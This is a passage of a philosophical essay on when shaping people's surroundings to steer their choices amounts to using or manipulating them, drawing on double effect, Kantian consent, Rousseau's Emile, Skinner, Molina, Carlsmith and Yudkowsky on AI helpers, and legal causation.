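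McMahan thinks Quinn's restricted version is too permissive. He imagines a passer-by who could give first aid to an accident victim at some small risk to herself. She is willing to take the risk until she notices the victim's organ donor card, remembers two friends who need transplants, and decides instead to call an ambulance that will arrive too late to save him. If the victim had no right to her help, Quinn's restricted version gives no special reason to object to what she did. McMahan proposes instead that intending someone's harmful involvement normally counts against an act, but that certain facts can cancel this objection, such as the person's consent, their guilt, or their duty to do what the agent wants from them. Jurors have a duty to serve, and drivers have a duty not to race past a school, so neither can complain that someone aimed to get them to do it.

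That deals with the speed bump, and perhaps with prices, since McMahan suggests that people who take part in a market implicitly consent to some harmful treatment by others. It doesn't deal with bridge B, because nobody has a duty to take the train and the planner hasn't asked whether the drivers mind.

### Whether people can assent to the plan

Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means. The word "merely" is important because people often use one another without wronging anybody, as when a customer uses a waiter to get dinner and the waiter uses the customer to get a tip. Kant's example of treating someone merely as a means is a borrower who promises to repay a loan but doesn't intend to. The lender, Kant says, "cannot possibly agree to my way of behaving toward him".

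Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill have built a test on this remark. In Korsgaard's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Treating Persons as Means* quotes, the test is whether the other person "can assent to your way of acting". According to O'Neill, a person can assent only if they had a real chance to prevent the use by refusing it. Deception removes this chance, because a customer whose repairman has invented a fault in the fridge doesn't know what there is to refuse. Coercion removes it too, because a mugger will take the money whatever the victim says.

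This is a test of possible consent, so the planner doesn't have to obtain actual consent. It also gives the right result for traffic lights, because everyone knows what they are for and they would work just as well if every driver had read the engineer's report.

The commuter bridge also seems to pass the test. The planner could announce that the city chose the site because it expects people to find the bridge convenient and stop using the old road. Commuters would still find it convenient, and anyone who resented the plan could stay on the old road. But if the planner shuts the old road, they can no longer refuse, even after hearing the announcement. The aim is the same in both versions, so here the test depends on something other than aim.

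It is unclear what exactly the test requires a commuter to be able to refuse. She can decline to cross the bridge, but she can't stop the city from building it there. If the test gave every resident a veto over every change to their surroundings, no city could build anything. It makes more sense to apply the test to what the planner wants her to do, which is to cross here in the morning.

The fitted messages fail in their original form. The man who dreads being late thinks he is getting traffic news. He can't refuse to let the planner play on his dread, because he doesn't know it is happening. If the message began by explaining that the city had picked it for him because he is easily frightened about the time, it would probably lose most of its effect. But if he had signed up for warnings about delays on his route, and the warnings were accurate, he could assent to that and the service would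 be useful. The teacher also passes, because she can tell her pupils what she hopes they will come to believe, and why, without spoiling the lesson.

So the test separates the two cases roughly where most people would, without ruling out every influence on the mind or every plan that relies on a response. This makes it more promising than a ban on aiming at reactions, but it has several problems of its own.

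The test is too strict in some cases. A jogger who has collapsed can't refuse resuscitation, but the passer-by who provides it does nothing wrong. One could apply the test only when the agent made refusal impossible, but that would still rule out some innocent lies. You might mislead your sister-in-law about where you will be on Saturday because she would never keep your wife's surprise party secret. In a more serious case, Derek Parfit imagines telling someone a lie that she will innocently pass on to a criminal, who would otherwise murder a witness. Korsgaard's *The Right to Lie* takes up this kind of problem, opening with the worry that Kant's theory leaves good people powerless against evil ones.

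In these examples it seems to help that the deceived person would share the goal. The sister-in-law wants the party to be a surprise too. Most drivers would like less traffic, so the planner could say the same about the fitted messages, but only up to a point. A man can want emptier roads and still object to someone frightening him to get them, and he might reasonably think there were other ways to do it.

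The test is also too lenient in some cases. Janice's father hid nothing when he spent a weekend making her feel guilty about her holiday, and she could have refused to give in. A rich man might offer to pay for the schooling of a poor woman's children if she becomes his personal slave. She understands and accepts the arrangement, but he still seems to be just using her.

Pauline Kleingeld holds that a person who uses someone else must, as a matter of principle, make the use conditional on that person's actual consent, not merely their possible consent. The planner of the commuter bridge never asked anybody, so if siting a bridge for people's response counts as using them, it fails this stricter test. But standing in a stranger's shadow to keep the sun out of your eyes fails it too, and that can't be right. *Never Merely as a Means* avoids this result by holding that consent matters only when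 acting without it would violate a duty the agent owes to that person. This fits the bridges quite well, since a city doesn't owe each commuter a personal request before it builds something useful, but it probably does owe its residents not to exploit their anxieties. The drawback is that we have to know what the planner owes people before we can apply the test, much as Nozick had to know people's rights before he could say whether a choice was voluntary.

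### How much of an effect belongs to the plan

All of these views need a way to decide what an agent intended, and Jonathan Bennett argued that this is harder than it looks. Strictly speaking, the terror bomber only needs the enemy to believe, until it surrenders, that the civilians are dead. His plan would still have worked if they all came back to life after the war. Philippa Foot had already raised the problem with a party of cavers whose only way out is blocked by a fat man stuck in the entrance. If they blew him up, it would be ridiculous for them to say that they meant only to blow him into small pieces and merely foresaw his death. But if some effects count as intended because they are so close to an intended one, these views must also say how close an effect has to be.

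A planner who closes a road to cars can make the same move, saying that the aim was only to have the cars somewhere else and that the plan did not include anyone losing a job they could reach only by driving. This is true in a sense. Very few plans need harm as such, so an agent that describes its aims narrowly enough will hardly ever count as intending any.

Quinn designed his version to avoid the problem, so we don't have to show that the terror bomber intended the deaths. He certainly intended his bombs to hit people, because hitting them served his purpose, and they were harmed by being hit. Similarly, the planner intended the drivers to leave the road, and they lost their jobs because they had to leave it.

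Fischer and colleagues reply that Quinn's distinction sorts cases badly. In one case, a man knows that a black box in the library, next to some valuable books, contains a bomb. He asks Mary, who knows nothing about the bomb, to fetch the box. She carries it far enough from the books to save them, and it kills her. In a second case, he carries the box to the far end of the library himself, puts it on the table where Mary is working, and runs. The books survive and Mary dies. He uses Mary in the first case, so his agency is direct. In the second he has no use for her, so his agency is indirect, and on Quinn's view what he does should be easier to justify. Almost nobody will think it is. If anything, the second case seems worse because her death served no purpose.

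"I didn't need them there" is also a poor defence for a planner. A planner who routes a motorway through a neighbourhood without considering its residents hasn't used them, but they have at least as much to complain about as people whose cooperation the planner wanted. Quinn could reply that other things are not equal in the library case, or that some indirect agency is also disrespectful. Fischer and colleagues anticipate the second reply and point out that if both direct and indirect agency can be disrespectful, disrespect can't be the reason for drawing a line between them.

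McMahan's paper, which he calls a friendly revision of Quinn, deals with some of this. On his definition, agency is direct if the agent intends to affect or involve someone and believes that the intended effect is itself bad for that person, or is enough to bring them significant harm or a high probability of it. The agent's belief replaces closeness as the test. The definition also handles a case that is a problem for Quinn's version. A man asks his rich uncle to go out in a storm and roll up the car windows, and lightning kills the uncle. If the nephew simply didn't want wet seats, he is no more to blame than anyone who sends a relative on an errand. If he sent his uncle out because of the one-in-a-million chance that lightning would kill him and leave the nephew an inheritance, he intended to expose his uncle to that risk, and McMahan thinks this changes the morality of the act entirely.

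Under this definition, the planner who closes the road can't disown the drivers' lost jobs if it was obvious that some drivers would lose them. The plan needs drivers to go elsewhere, but it doesn't need the shopkeepers on the old road to do anything, so the shopkeepers' losses are a side effect, however certain they are. The planner still has to show that the bridge is worth those losses. But it is a little uncomfortable that the shopkeepers, who may lose everything, have the weaker complaint under this theory.

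The approach still has defenders. *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014) builds a secular version on Quinn's distinction and restricts it to cases where the good can't be achieved unless somebody is harmed, and where the harm is the least serious one that will achieve it. Under this restriction, the man with the bomb can't appeal to the doctrine at all if he could have put the box in an empty room.

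### Whether intentions can make an act wrong

Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that intentions bear on what someone may do. Suppose a pilot's superiors have ordered him to bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and he asks whether he may. It would be very odd to answer that it depends on what he would intend as he dropped the bombs. He should consider the town, the war and the likely deaths, not his own intentions.

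T. M. Scanlon takes a similar view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that an intention to cause harm can show a flaw in an agent's reasoning but doesn't make a permissible act impermissible. Parfit supports this with the example of a gangster who regards the woman serving his coffee as a mere tool. He would treat her in any way that suited him, but today it suits him to pay and leave. His attitude is appalling, but buying the coffee isn't wrong. In *Failures of Just War Theory*, Kamm challenges the example that the doctrine's defenders rely on most, arguing that even terror bombing is sometimes permissible.

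If the two bridges are identical, Thomson and Scanlon seem to be right about them. A council deciding whether to approve the bridge should ask what it will cost and how it will affect the commuters, the shops and the port. It would be strange to reject a good design because the planner had hoped people would use it.

McMahan's rich uncle is the natural counterexample, since the nephew says the same words and creates the same risk in both versions. Scanlon could reply that the nephew shows himself to be a would-be murderer but does nothing impermissible. People will differ about whether that is enough, but I suspect most would say that he shouldn't have sent his uncle out for that reason. That judgement is hard to express if we may criticise only his character.

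A better reply, at least for planners, is that agents with different aims seldom act alike for long. Fischer and colleagues describe a man named Bill who wants Sam dead. Bill expects a drunk driver to kill Sam, but he waits in the car park in case that doesn't happen. Someone who merely foresaw the accident would have stayed at home. Likewise, if few drivers switch to trains after the city builds bridge B, its planner has a reason to raise the tolls or narrow the approach road, and to keep adjusting until they do. The freight planner has no such reason, because the lorries are already getting through. So even if Scanlon is right that the aim doesn't make the bridge itself impermissible, the council has a good reason to ask about it, because it bears on what the planner will do later.

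Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, think the distinction between aiming at people's reactions and foreseeing them does not matter in itself. A city that builds A because it refuses to count on people's reactions gives up ten hours a day, and a consequentialist will ask who is better off as a result. When the drivers who switch are content, there is no good answer, and refusing to build B looks like concern for the planner's own moral purity.

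Agreement is harder when some people are harmed for others' benefit. A surgeon could save five patients who need transplants by taking the organs of one unwilling patient. Kantians and many others think she mustn't. A consequentialist has to say either that taking the organs would be right or that it would have worse results than it appears to. But the case doesn't prove that intention is what matters, because the surgeon also cuts up a man who has refused, which would be a grave wrong on almost any account of what people owe each other.

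Many critics of double effect aren't consequentialists. They argue that where the doctrine gives a plausible answer, more specific principles justify it. The law of war, for instance, forbids attacks aimed at civilians, but it also requires armies to take precautions and, where they can, to warn civilians and move them away from military targets. None of these further duties follows from the distinction between means and side effects. The equivalents for a planner are notice, consultation and compensation. A shopkeeper on the old road would probably benefit more from a year's warning and help with moving than from being told that the planner didn't intend her business to fail.

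### What people mean by "intentionally"

People's confidence about whether a planner intended a result may depend on whether they like that result. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, tested this on 78 people in a Manhattan park. Each read a story in which a vice-president tells a company's chairman about a new programme that will increase profits. Half of them, chosen at random, read that the programme would also harm the environment, and the other half read that it would also help the environment. In both versions the chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about that and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment is harmed or helped as predicted.

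Of the people who read about the harm, 82 per cent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 per cent of those who read about the benefit said he helped it intentionally. His attitude and his reason for acting were the same in both stories.

Knobe then tried a military version on 42 other people. A lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill sends a squad there, which moves the soldiers either into the line of fire or out of it. When the order put them in danger, 77 per cent said he did so intentionally, compared with 30 per cent when it took them out of danger. Across the two experiments, people gave the men who did harm an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame, and the men who did good 1.4 out of 6 for praise. *The Knobe Effect* lists replications with many other stories, in other cultures and with people of other ages, so the result isn't peculiar to chairmen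 or to New Yorkers.

In a later reply to two critics, Knobe concluded that moral considerations play an important role in how people use the word "intentionally". Researchers disagree about why. Some think the everyday concept of intentional action is partly moral. Others look for an explanation that doesn't make morality part of the concept, for example that people use the word because they want to blame the chairman.

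Either explanation is awkward for anyone who defends double effect by appealing to what seems intended. Suppose someone steers a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill a workman. If she does it to save five people, most of us describe his death as a side effect. If she does it to save a rare wildflower, we are tempted to say she killed him intentionally, although his death was no more useful to her than in the first case. If we call a harm intended because we have already decided that causing it was wrong, we can't use the intention to explain why it was wrong.

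There may still be a real difference between aiming and foreseeing, despite these experiments. Knobe asked people how they would apply a word, and they may have been reacting to the chairman's indifference, and it is fair to blame him for that. By Ward and colleagues' test, the environmental damage was a side effect, because he would have wanted the profits just as much even if the damage were going to happen anyway. But the results are a good reason to settle disputes about a planner's aims with that kind of test rather than by asking whether the planner caused an effect "intentionally". Residents will tend to say yes if they hate what the bridge has done to their street and no if they like it.

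## Complete control through surroundings

The planners discussed so far control only a few roads and bridges, and they know only roughly how commuters will react. A commuter could move house or react in a way they didn't expect. Suppose instead that an agent controlled everything around a person and could foresee how she would react to each arrangement. It could then get her to do almost anything it wanted without interfering with her mind, and it is no longer obvious what she would gain from having her mind left alone.

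### Rousseau's tutor

Rousseau, in *Emile or On Education* (1762), describes the upbringing of an imaginary boy whose tutor comes close to this kind of control. The tutor's method relies on a distinction between dependence on things, which comes from nature, and dependence on men, which comes from society. Rousseau thinks the first does no harm to freedom and produces no vices, while the second produces every vice and corrupts master and slave alike. A boy who can't reach an apple depends on the height of the branch. If his father won't pass him one, he depends on his father's will, and he may learn to beg, sulk or lie to change it.

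Rousseau therefore tells the tutor to keep the child dependent on things alone. The tutor gives no orders and doesn't reason with the child about his duties. If the boy breaks his bedroom window, the tutor at first lets the wind blow in. Rousseau's psychological reason is that people patiently put up with the necessity of things but not with the ill will of others. He says no child has ever rebelled against the answer "There is no more", unless the child believed it was a lie.

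That exception matters because the tutor arranges much of the necessity himself. The child doesn't yet know what is possible, so the tutor can widen or narrow the limits around him as he likes.

Rousseau's most detailed example is about a different boy, a spoiled child he says he looked after for a few weeks. The boy liked to demand a walk whenever Rousseau was busiest. Rousseau first gave him a game he loved, then suggested a walk just when he was most absorbed in it. The boy refused, and Rousseau gave way. The next day Rousseau made sure the boy was bored, and made himself look busy. When the boy demanded a walk, Rousseau replied that the boy had taught him to do as he pleased, and that he didn't want to go out. The boy said he would go alone, and Rousseau let him. But when the boy ordered a servant to come along, the servant said he was too busy, as he had been instructed to.

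In the street, the neighbours said the boy must be a good-for-nothing whose father had thrown him out. Some boys of his own age jeered at him. A friend of Rousseau's, whom the boy had never met, followed him unseen and spoke to him at a suitable moment. After half an hour, the friend brought the thoroughly embarrassed boy home. His father, who had agreed to the plan, met him on the stairs and told him that if he went out alone again he needn't come back. Rousseau didn't scold him, but waited until the next day to take him for a walk, so that the boy wouldn't suspect that it had been a game. The boy never threatened to go out alone again.

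The lesson that Rousseau says came to the boy "from the thing itself" took a servant, a friend, a father and a street full of people to teach, and at least three of them were following a plan. Emile's own lesson about property also depends on another person. He plants beans and waters them every day with his tutor, until the gardener tears them up because they have ruined the melons he had sown there. Emile learns to respect other people's property from the angry gardener, without hearing a lecture about it.

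Rousseau advises the tutor to let the boy "always believe he is the master" while the tutor stays in control. The boy should do only what he wants, but he should want only what the tutor wants him to do and never take a step the tutor hasn't foreseen. Rousseau openly calls this subjection, writing that "there is no subjection so perfect as that which keeps the appearance of freedom." Hiding the control also makes it more effective, because a child who has nobody to resist has nothing to hide, so the tutor can study him at leisure and predict him better.

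Dependence on things might leave people free for two reasons. The first is that nobody chose the limits, so people who can't cross a river, for example, aren't obeying anybody. The second is that people don't resent limits they believe nobody chose, and so don't become servile or devious. Only the second reason applies to the tutor's pupil, and only until he finds out that the tutor chose his limits.

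This is why critics see the method as rule by a hidden person. Jean Starobinski, reviewing a hostile study of Rousseau by Lester Crocker in The New York Review of Books in 1973, agreed with Crocker that the pupil thinks he is making his own choices when an unseen power is forcing them on him. Starobinski called this "the politics of the hidden hand" and thought it treated people like objects. Rousseau disliked hidden control when he thought it was directed at him, and Starobinski mentions his obsessive belief that enemies were secretly plotting his ruin.

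Iheoma (1997), in *Rousseau's Views on Teaching*, reads Rousseau more kindly, as trying to balance a child's freedom against the control that any education requires. The tutor doesn't force lessons on a child who is too young to understand them, and he wants the boy to become a rational and moral adult. But Iheoma acknowledges the extent of the control, quoting the educationist John Darling's remark that the tutor means "to achieve and maintain total control".

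The tutor's control may be acceptable because it ends. Starobinski points out that the tutor retires once his work is done, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Jacques Rousseau* describes the tutor changing from a manipulator of the boy's environment into the young man's trusted adviser. Adults have power over small children whatever they do, and a tutor who uses that power to raise someone who can manage without him has arguably used it well. This is a reasonable defence of a teacher, though the boy on the walk might still have deserved more honesty. A government or an online platform can't easily use the same defence, because the people it deals with are already adults and it doesn't plan to give up its control.

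### Whether something always controls us

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner thought that the usual objections to this kind of control wrongly assumed that people would otherwise be free. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971) he argued that what people do depends on their genes and their surroundings, especially the consequences of similar actions in the past. A rat that gets food when it presses a lever will press it more often, and Skinner thought that far more complicated forms of the same principle explained human conduct. If so, the pupil wasn't free before the tutor arrived, and a tutor who refuses to arrange a child's surroundings only leaves the child under the control of the weather, the other children in the street and luck. Skinner thought that nobody can choose to live without control, so the only sensible questions are who or what should exercise it and how well it works.

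Skinner had already imagined a community run on these lines in his novel *Walden Two* (1948). The community's founder says that its members feel free because they do what they want, although its designers have shaped what they want. This is very close to Rousseau's advice, which Skinner discusses in the later book. He thought Rousseau relied too much on the kindness of teachers. Skinner's own safeguard was what he called countercontrol, people's ability to make those who control them better or worse off. He thought that children, prisoners and the old are often treated badly because they have so little of it.

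One reply is that Skinner confuses causing with controlling. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Elbow Room* (1984) that to control something is to be able to drive it into whatever state one wants. A drought may cause a farmer to plant beans instead of maize, but it has no preference about what he plants and won't change in response if he digs a well. A tutor who wanted him to grow beans might respond to the well by looking for another way to stop him growing maize. People's conduct always has causes in their surroundings, but it doesn't follow that something is always controlling them.

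The reply works less well for an agent that already controls everything. If it controls the weather and knows what the farmer will plant in wet years and dry ones, then leaving the weather alone is also a decision about his crops. The agent can decide not to use the weather to influence what he plants, but its decision will still affect what he plants. Skinner was right to ask who is in charge once somebody has that much power, though he was probably wrong that everybody is always under control.

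### Power over nature and power over people

C. S. Lewis had asked this question in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that what we call man's power over nature is really a power that some people have over others, with nature as the instrument. His examples were the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. People who own aeroplanes can refuse to carry others or can bomb them, and those who own transmitters can broadcast propaganda at them. Contraception gives the living power over later generations, who have no say in whether they will exist.

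Lewis then imagined an age that had also mastered human nature and could give everyone born afterwards whatever values it chose. He called the small group who would do this the conditioners. Lewis thought that when parents and teachers in the past tried to shape the young, they passed on moral standards they believed applied to themselves too. The conditioners would invent the standards. He compared them to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. People born later might own wonderful machines, but they would be weaker than their ancestors, because the conditioners had already decided how those machines would be used.

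The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes up this argument because he thinks advanced AI could put a few people in much the same position as the conditioners. He shares some of Lewis's worry, but he thinks Lewis was wrong to assume that the more freedom the conditioners use, the less is left for everyone else. Suppose Carlsmith can create either Alice, who would care only about making paperclips, or Bob, who would love joy. Whoever he creates will receive a machine that can make either paperclips or joy. He creates Bob, knowing that Bob will use the machine to make joy.

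Carlsmith thinks this doesn't make Bob less free. Bob can deliberate for as long as he likes, and nobody will stop him if he decides to make paperclips. Someone with exactly the same brain, abilities and surroundings might have come into existence by chance, and we wouldn't normally call that person unfree. It would be odd if Bob had to search his ancestry for anyone who had planned him before he could know whether he was free to leave his job.

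This assumes compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even if earlier causes fully explain it. Many people reject that view and would say Bob isn't free. But they would have to say the same about a Bob whom nobody had planned, so they couldn't blame his lack of freedom on Carlsmith.

Carlsmith doesn't think that this excuses every way of shaping people's values. Creating Bob is very different from breaking into Alice's house while she sleeps and altering her brain so that she cares about joy, since Alice already has values and would object. He also thinks it matters how people try to change his moral views. He is happy for them to offer him thought experiments, but he wouldn't want them to adjust his neurons directly. Someone could also behave like a tyrant without altering any existing mind, for example by filling the future with happy, loyal copies of himself.

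If the people with this power chose not to use it, Carlsmith argues, the future's values would depend on chance, natural selection and whoever else was still trying to influence them. Chance has one advantage, since people can't be dominated by it in the way they can be by a person. But it has also given us smallpox and dementia, and Carlsmith sees no reason in principle to prefer it.

Carlsmith's argument about Bob is convincing, but it doesn't clear Rousseau's tutor. Carlsmith gives Bob the machine and then leaves him alone, while the tutor keeps making new arrangements. If the boy had enjoyed wandering around town by himself, Rousseau would presumably have tried something else. Bob's surroundings could have come about by chance, but surroundings that keep changing in response to what someone does, always towards the same result, almost certainly couldn't. So the boy's situation differs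 from that of someone nobody is managing, in a way that Bob's doesn't.

### A God who knows what people would do

Starobinski thought that Rousseau's tutor expressed a common eighteenth-century wish to take over the role of Providence. Theologians had long asked how Providence itself could leave anyone free. In his *Concordia* (1588), the Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina gave one of the most influential answers. He wanted to hold both that God governs everything that happens and that people make free choices God doesn't cause.

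Molina's solution puts God's knowledge and decisions in an order of explanation, though all of them are eternal. God knows everything that could possibly happen. He also knows what each possible person would freely do in every situation in which he might place them, and Molina called this middle knowledge. God uses this knowledge to decide which people and situations to create, and so he knows what will actually happen. For example, God knows that if Peter is in a certain courtyard and someone asks whether he follows Jesus, he will freely deny it. God doesn't make this true, but he does decide whether Peter will be in the courtyard.

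The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga developed a similar view in *The Nature of Necessity* (1974), which distinguishes two ways God can bring something about. God *strongly actualises* whatever he causes directly, such as the existence of the courtyard. He *weakly actualises* a result if he strongly actualises something else that would lead to it, perhaps through somebody's free choice. God could bring about Peter's denial only by weakly actualising it, because Peter would not have been free if God had caused it directly.

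Plantinga illustrates the limits of this power with a corrupt mayor of Boston, who accepts a $35,000 bribe to drop his opposition to a new road. Suppose he would also have freely accepted $20,000, and God knows this. God could then get him to accept by arranging that offer. But God could not bring about a world in which the mayor receives that offer, is free to refuse it, and does refuse it, because he would accept if left free, and making him refuse would take away his freedom. So even an all-powerful being that controls every circumstance doesn't control what free people would do in each one.

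Critics object that this God is still a manipulator. William Hasker, who thinks that God takes risks in creating free people, complains that Molina's God always knows which button to push to get the response he wants. Molina's God is like the planner who can perfectly forecast how commuters would react to every possible site, but he also chooses the weather, the commuters and their parents.

Molina's defenders can answer that God does none of the things that usually make influence manipulative, such as deceiving Peter or exploiting some weakness to stop him thinking. The danger in the courtyard is real, Peter responds to it for his own reasons, and God didn't decide how he would respond. Defenders also say that God permits people's sins for the sake of some good without intending the sins, and that a good God would hardly do better to ignore what he knew and place people at random. A parent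 who knows that her child gets into fights when he is tired doesn't manipulate him by putting him to bed early.

On Molina's view, God doesn't choose how people respond, but this may not protect them much. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a person would do what an agent wants in any given situation, and that the agent can choose among 1,000 situations with independent results. The chance that none of them would work is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. An agent that knows which situations would work can therefore almost always get its way, even though it has no control over how the person would respond in each one. The exception is someone who would refuse in every situation the agent could arrange, such as a mayor who would never take a bribe of any size from anybody.

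An agent whose forecasts were right 99 times out of 100 would raise nearly the same problem as one with middle knowledge. This matters because middle knowledge may be impossible. Robert Adams argued in 1977 that nothing could make it true that a person would freely do one thing rather than another in a situation that never arises. If he is right, even God can't have the forecasts that Molina describes.

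The remaining defence relies on God's goodness. God's purposes include Peter's good, which God understands better than Peter does. Someone who believes this has a reason to accept having their circumstances arranged by God, much as Rousseau expected his readers to trust the tutor, but this belief gives nobody a reason to accept the same treatment from a city planner. Philosophers also use stories about manipulators to debate the separate question of whether Peter would still be to blame for what he did.

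### Two ways to make someone a millionaire

Bob and Peter may both choose freely, but it is less clear how much difference their choices make. If Bob had been going to make paperclips, Carlsmith would have created somebody else. Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Free to Optimize* gives a way to ask this question quantitatively.

The essay compares the AI that gave a man $250, to bring his predicted earnings up to $1,000,000, with a second AI whose policy is to give him $1,000,000 however much he earns. Write *e* for what he earns and *W* for what he ends up with, and suppose that both AIs predict perfectly. The first AI always makes up any shortfall, so

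*W* = *e* + max(0, 1,000,000 − *e*) = max(*e*, 1,000,000).

With the second AI,

*W* = *e* + 1,000,000.

| He earns | Gift from the first AI | He ends up with | Gift from the second AI | He ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
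| $1,200,000 | $0 | $1,200,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,200,000 |

With the first AI, his earnings don't affect what he ends up with unless they exceed a million, while with the second, every dollar he earns makes him a dollar richer. The second AI gives him 4,000 times as much, but Yudkowsky concludes that it constrains him less because it leaves more of the result up to him.

Two formulas for the man's wealth are correct, depending on what is held fixed. The first AI hands over $250 and leaves, so if he then stopped working, he would have only $250. With the gift held fixed, his wealth is therefore *e* + 250 and depends on his work. The earlier formula holds the AI's policy fixed instead, and under that policy the AI would have foreseen him working less and given him more.

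The question of which formula he should care about raises the same disagreement as Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to also take a second box containing $1,000. Some people take both boxes because the money is already there or it isn't, while others take one because the predictor will have foreseen whatever they decide. Yudkowsky takes one box, and he treats the AI's gift in the same way. Someone who takes both boxes may prefer *e* + 250.

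Even on Yudkowsky's view, the man's efforts can still make some difference. The AI wants him to have *at least* a million, so he could still end up with $1,200,000 by earning it. An AI that wanted him to have exactly a million would have to take the extra $200,000 away. An intermediate policy would be to pay half of any shortfall. He would then end up with 500,000 + *e*/2 dollars as long as he earned less than a million, so each extra dollar he earned would leave him fifty cents richer. If he earned $999,750, that AI would give him only $125, half as much as the first AI, while leaving him more influence over the total. The size of the gift is therefore a poor guide to how much it constrains him.

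Some welfare benefits work like the first AI. If a benefit falls by a pound for every pound someone earns, she is no better off for working until she earns more than the benefit is worth, and she may give up work when she realises this. Yudkowsky treats this loss of motivation as a separate danger, because relying on help can weaken people's will to try even if their efforts would still make a difference. He considers whether a helper could solve this by pretending that no help will come. He answers that people can want to actually steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. This is also a good reply to Rousseau, whose pupil believes he steers his own life but has very little control over it.

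The hardest objection concerns a third AI, which also gives the man $1,000,000, but only because it predicts that he will earn $999,750 and wants him to end up with exactly $1,999,750. If he had been going to earn less, it would have given him more. He receives the same gift as he would from the second AI and ends up just as rich, yet Yudkowsky accepts that the third AI leaves him no influence over the result. The value of the help then seems to depend on how the helper reasoned. That seems strange, and it would make helping people very difficult, since a helper could do exactly the right thing and still wrong them by reasoning about it in the wrong way.

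Yudkowsky replies that in some matters people care only about the result. If he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't mind whether he or an AI found the cure. But people also care how their own lives go, and if someone would rather not have an outside agent optimise him too hard, a helper should respect that. He adds that different reasoning usually leads to different actions, since an AI would probably never hand over exactly $250 unless it was aiming at a particular total.

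A reader's comment beneath the essay suggests a better answer, that what matters is how the AI would have acted if the man had worked more or less. Two AIs that reasoned in completely different ways but followed the same policy would leave him the same influence. This makes the preference much less peculiar. If a judge would have convicted a defendant whatever the evidence showed, the defendant has a serious complaint even if he is guilty and the sentence is correct. His complaint is that nothing he said in court could have changed the result, and he can make it without knowing the judge's private thoughts.

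In practice, the man can't tell the second AI from the third by looking at his bank account. He would need to know the AI's policy and have some assurance that it will stick to it. Yudkowsky suggests that a powerful helper should improve the rules of the world and otherwise leave people alone.

It would also be a mistake to want every result to depend on one's own efforts. Most people are glad that a fire brigade will come even if they left the stove on. An AI that made sure nobody ended up with less than $10,000 would use a formula, max(*e*, 10,000), of the same kind as the first AI's, but someone who could earn $999,750 would hardly notice it. The first AI sets its minimum above what the man was going to earn by himself, which is why so little of the result is his own doing.

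## Who is responsible for what people do in response

When an agent changes only people's surroundings and things go badly, its obvious defence is that other people decided what to do. The planner built a bridge, but nobody made the residents stop using the shops on the old road. Because the residents' choices came between the bridge and the shops' bankruptcies, the responsibility can seem to be theirs.

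### When someone else's choice breaks the chain

The best-known version of this defence comes from law. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that courts rely on an everyday distinction, which *Causation Outside the Law* describes as one between causes and "mere conditions". A house can't burn without oxygen, but we say the dropped match caused the fire. Hart and Honoré thought we tend to pick out voluntary human acts, and whatever was abnormal in the circumstances, as causes. If a man who knows a hurricane is coming loosens the bracing of his neighbour's roof, we blame him, rather than the wind, for the collapse. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers argues that psychologists' experiments support both principles.

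A later act can displace an earlier one as the cause of a harm in the same way. On Hart and Honoré's principle, a free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the causal chain between someone else's earlier act and the harm that follows. In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken. The fire is about to go out when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on it, and the forest burns down. Although the smoker was careless, it was the stranger who caused the forest fire.

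PastPaperHero, a site of revision notes for law students, contrasts two English cases in which people died as a result of their own choices. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), the defendant prepared heroin for a man who injected himself and died, and the House of Lords held that the man's own choice broke the causal link between the defendant's act and the death. In *R v Wallace* (2018), the victim chose euthanasia after suffering catastrophic injuries, and that choice didn't count as free in the same way. So a planner who leaves people no tolerable alternative, or who keeps their choice from being informed by hiding a danger, can't escape responsibility by pointing to that choice.

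A person can be responsible for what someone else freely chooses to do. If a woman pays a man to burn down a warehouse, he acts freely, but she is still responsible because she gave him a reason to do it and meant him to act on it. People can also be responsible when they create an opportunity they had a duty to guard against. In an English case from 1948, a decorator went out for wallpaper and left his client's front door unlocked, and a thief walked in and took her jewellery. The thief chose freely, but the decorator had to pay because his duties to her included keeping thieves out.

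The freight planner's bridge gave residents an opportunity to shop elsewhere, and they took it. On Hart and Honoré's view, the planner didn't cause the shops to close unless the city had a duty to protect them. But suppose the bridge has an unlit footway where a gang robs people. Although the robbers also act freely, a city probably has a duty to light its footways, so the planner is in the same position as the decorator.

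The commuter planner gave people a reason to cross at that spot and meant them to act on it. This is a mild form of inducement, so the commuters' free choice doesn't relieve the planner of responsibility for their crossing there. It may still relieve the planner of responsibility for what happened to the shops, since nobody induced the commuters to abandon them. The planner would lose that defence too if they had wanted the commuters gone so that the shops would fail.

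Joel Feinberg thought that the more we can expect people to act in a certain way, the less their voluntary acts break the causal chain. If he is right, the better a powerful agent's forecasts became, the less it could use other people's choices as an excuse. Hart and Honoré could reply that a woman who knows her husband will order the fish doesn't cause him to order it. That seems right, but she has no duty to stop him, while a city that knows which street its bridge will ruin probably has a duty to do something about it.

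The shoppers' choices were also probably not informed. Each shopper knew that one shop would lose one customer, and no single departure ruined anybody. If the planner had a reliable forecast, only the planner knew the combined effect of all the choices.

### Managing people and answering to them

The planner's defence assumes that the shoppers can be held responsible for what they do, but a planner who has spent months modelling them may no longer see them that way.

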